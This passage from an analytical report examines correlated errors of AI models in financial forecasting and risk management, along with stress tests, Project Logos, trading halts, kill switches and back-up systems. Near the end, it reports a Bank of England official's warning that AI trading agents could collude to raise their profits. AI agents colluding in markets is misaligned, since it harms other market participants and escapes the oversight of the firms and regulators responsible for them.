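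The models may also have learned some of the answers in training, since Spiro questioned them in 2025 about events dating back to 2019. To check for this, Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. This check would miss an answer that only one or two models had learned, and it may have removed some questions that were simply easy.

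The models in this study are much older than the best forecasting systems of 2026, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what AI can do now. It is unclear whether newer forecasters make more independent errors. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because in most of the studies of test questions, stronger models made mistakes that were more alike. Searching for news could make newer systems' errors more independent if they read different sources, or less so if they all find the same article.

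Spiro also looked for signs that the models' bias had spread to people. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the correct answers, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no clear effect.

This is weak reassurance. If the models' true influence had been as large as Spiro's best estimate, a study of this size would have detected it only 23% of the time. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with forecasts from early 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots and no one could have consulted the later models in the study. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, who are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

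Spiro suggests that models may also share people's biases because they learned them from their training data. Before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus community overestimated events in largely the same subjects as the models later did (correlation 0.87). After the launch, the resemblance disappeared, but these comparisons cover only five subjects and the change could easily be due to chance. If Spiro is right, a model asked to check a forecast may repeat the forecaster's own mistake while appearing to be an independent source.

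For a supervisor, the most dangerous mistake that banks' models could share would be underestimating a rare loss. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that AI models learn from past data, which may contain few or no examples of such losses. If every bank's model gives the same low estimate, the banks may all take too much risk. They may then all try to shed that risk when evidence emerges that the estimate was wrong, so a run can start before the loss occurs.

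AI could be more useful for suggesting possible dangers than for estimating their probabilities. Breeden has suggested that AI agents could combine many kinds of data to write scenarios of how current conditions might go wrong. The agents might then test these scenarios on a "digital twin", a computer model of the financial system and the firms in it. People would still have to decide which scenarios deserved attention. Otherwise, they would have a longer version of the IMF's "laundry list".

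### System-wide work by financial authorities

Financial authorities have begun to study AI across the whole financial system, but most of their results so far concern either AI or markets in general. Most results that combine the two are still to come.

Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, made the most methodical attempt to link AI to other weaknesses. They listed eleven existing features of AI, such as its speed and the small number of providers, and judged which of five sources of systemic risk each could worsen. They judged that the difficulty of monitoring AI systems could worsen all five, and that the small number of providers and the similarity between models could each worsen four.

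They did not estimate the strength of these links, and they note that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. Authorities can therefore use the result to decide where to look, but not to work out how much capital a bank needs.

The committee also explains why a traditional stress test can miss the effects of similar models. Such tests often use a table of what each bank owes the others. Two banks that owe each other nothing have a zero in the table, even if they use the same AI model and would sell the same assets at the same time.

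The Bank of England (2024) had already developed a way to study firms' reactions. In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, it asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe market shock. Together, these firms accounted for more than 60% of trading in gilts (British government bonds).

The imaginary shock lasted ten working days and included the failure of a hedge fund. Each firm calculated its losses and the cash it would need, and told the Bank what it would do. The Bank worked out how these actions would combine and ran a second round based on the results.

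It found that the firms' reactions made the original shock worse. Firms would have tried to sell more sterling corporate bonds than the available buyers would take. Many firms' plans also depended on other firms behaving differently from how those firms said they would. For example, investment funds and insurers expected to raise cash through extra repo (short-term loans secured on bonds), but the banks were generally unwilling to provide it.

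If ten funds each plan to borrow an extra £1 billion and the banks will lend only £2 billion in total, the funds will be £8 billion short. No test of a single firm would reveal this shortfall, because each fund's plan looks reasonable by itself.

The exercise's method would suit the study of AI, though that was not its purpose. Firms would have to show the scenario to the AI agents they use, because their staff may not know how an agent would respond. The method's slowness would be a difficulty, because the Bank published the final report 17 months after announcing the exercise in June 2023, and AI suppliers could have replaced their models several times in that period. A supervisor could shorten the process by running the agents directly, but only if firms were willing to share them.

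The Bank of England's second exercise of this kind covers private markets, where investors lend to or own companies without trading on a public exchange. The Bank planned two rounds and a final report in early 2027 (Bank of England, 2025).

Members of the British parliament have asked for a stress test specifically about AI. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), sent to the Treasury Committee in April, said that the Bank of England agreed such tests were valuable, was analysing AI scenarios, and wanted its wider stress tests to cover a broad range of the possible outcomes of AI. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) still described a test of AI's effects as under consideration.

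In the Bank of England's July 2026 scenario, investors lose faith in the profits they expect from AI, and American shares fall by 45% over six quarters. The extra interest companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank concluded that its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which British banks withstood, already covered an economic shock of this size.

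Unlike most work on AI and systemic risk, the Bank's analysis estimates the size of a loss. But it treats AI as an investment that disappoints and leaves out trading by AI agents. The scenario also assumes, in effect, that the damage does not reach American and British government bonds, which continue to trade normally. The Bank acknowledges that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not.

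The Bank also named three things that could make a fall in AI shares worse: concentrated holdings, similar bets on rising prices, and borrowed money. All three contributed to the sell-off that summer. This success for foresight was limited because AI hardware shares had peaked two weeks before the Bank published its analysis, and readers could not have learned from it which fund would get into trouble.

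The experiment most directly aimed at correlated behaviour is *Project Logos*, which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the German central bank. Researchers will have AI agents manage investments in a simulated market, compare them with simple programs that follow fixed rules, and then look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike.

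The comparison matters because investors can have good reasons to sell at the same time. If a shock made 65% of the AI managers and 60% of the rule-based managers sell, AI would account for only a small part of the selling. If only 20% of the rule-based managers sold, AI would account for most of it.

The researchers also plan to study how the agents amplify stress and whether changes to the market or the agents could prevent this. The BIS lists a proof of concept and a report as the intended results. The project covers decisions about which assets to hold, so other researchers would have to study whether AI agents withdraw funding from banks in a panic.

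Officials continue to warn about the danger. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined how markets might behave when many AI agents respond to similar information, Business Quarter reported. Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion differs from correlated mistakes because it increases the agents' profits, whereas a shared mistake may cause them all to lose money.

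The Financial Stability Board has concentrated on what institutions should do, and in June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Better practice at each firm should reduce the number of faults. But a supervisor who checked 100 banks against a list of these practices could find that all of them had tested their models properly and still not know that 80 of them had tested the same model.

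### Limiting the damage from any trigger

Authorities can also prepare for a crisis without predicting its cause. Suppose there are ten possible triggers, each of which has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year and would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. Predicting one trigger perfectly and preventing it would save an average of $1 billion a year. Reducing the damage from all ten by a quarter would save an average of $2.5 billion a year, even if nobody knew which trigger was coming.

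The argument for resilience is strong, but few measures work against every trigger. Capital absorbs losses whether they come from mortgages, AI shares or bad advice from a model, but it does not restart a payment system. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that banks may need more capital because AI makes cyberattacks more frequent, and more cash or easily sold assets because depositors can leave faster. Supervisors could also demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly.

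If shareholders expect a return of 10% and lenders accept 4%, a bank that replaces debt worth 4% of its assets with capital raises its funding costs by 0.24 percentage points. The true increase may be smaller, since investors should accept lower returns from a safer bank. Deciding how much capital is enough is harder, because even though a buffer works without a forecast of the trigger, someone still has to estimate the size of the loss.

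Cecchetti and colleagues think existing financial rules, with some adjustment, are probably sufficient to keep the system resilient. But they also write that the use of similar models and reliance on a few suppliers may require changes beyond the present framework. Extra capital would not make banks less likely to all make the same mistake, though it would help them survive it.

Trading halts aim to slow a crisis down, and recent events in the gilt market show why speed matters. In autumn 2022, British pension funds and insurers that needed cash sold gilts so quickly that the market stopped working properly and the Bank of England had to step in. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as much, but over a month instead of a week, and the market kept working. The two episodes differed in other ways, including stronger safeguards and buying by some hedge funds in 2026. Still, the larger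 sale did less harm, which suggests that AI agents could do damage simply by selling faster than people do.

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive and staff time to find a faulty program. Cecchetti and colleagues expect authorities to need halts more often, and in more markets, if AI trading becomes common. But traders who see a halt approaching may hurry to sell before it begins. Research the committee cites found that prices swing much more widely near the threshold that triggers a halt.

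Halts also work less well when the same or similar assets trade in several places. If a fund needs $100 million and plans to raise half in each of two markets, a halt in one sends the whole sale to the other. In the Flash Crash of 2010, many shares kept falling after the pause in futures trading. Authorities could halt all the markets together, but they would have to agree on the rules in advance, and trading may move to countries that have not joined.

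Breeden has raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that would stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that in February 2026, four months before Breeden's speech, some members of an expert group set up by the Bank and the FCA asked whether such controls could disrupt critical functions. Their example was a switch that shuts off one system but also holds up payments across the financial system. The group also discussed how the speed of AI agents could make kill switches and trading halts harder to use in time.

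The main protection against outages is a separate back-up. Breeden asks whether important firms should have a second system that shares nothing with the first, or be able to rebuild the first from scratch. Another option is to let one bank take over another's basic services in an emergency. Her example is Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022.

A back-up helps more when it is more separate from the main system. If a bank's main system and its back-up are each down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both systems run the same security software, both will be down at once for about 44 hours a year. Full separation means paying for two sets of software, equipment and expertise, and testing both. Large banks may manage this, but the Bank of England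 has noted that the cost of cyber resilience can already be a barrier to growth for smaller firms.

Buying from different AI suppliers is cheaper for a bank that already uses several AI products. It helps most when one supplier has an outage, provided the others can handle the extra demand. It protects much less against bad advice, because models from different developers make many of the same errors. Cecchetti and colleagues add that if firms turned to freely available models to avoid the large suppliers, supervisors might find it harder to see which models those firms were using.

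A bank that pays for a separate back-up or an unusual model also bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the banks that would have suffered in a joint failure. Banks will therefore probably buy too little of this protection on their own. Cecchetti and colleagues propose making AI suppliers lose money when their systems cause harm. That would require clear rules about who is legally responsible for an AI system's decisions. It would also require cooperation beyond finance, because the suppliers are not financial institutions and most of them are based outside the European Union.
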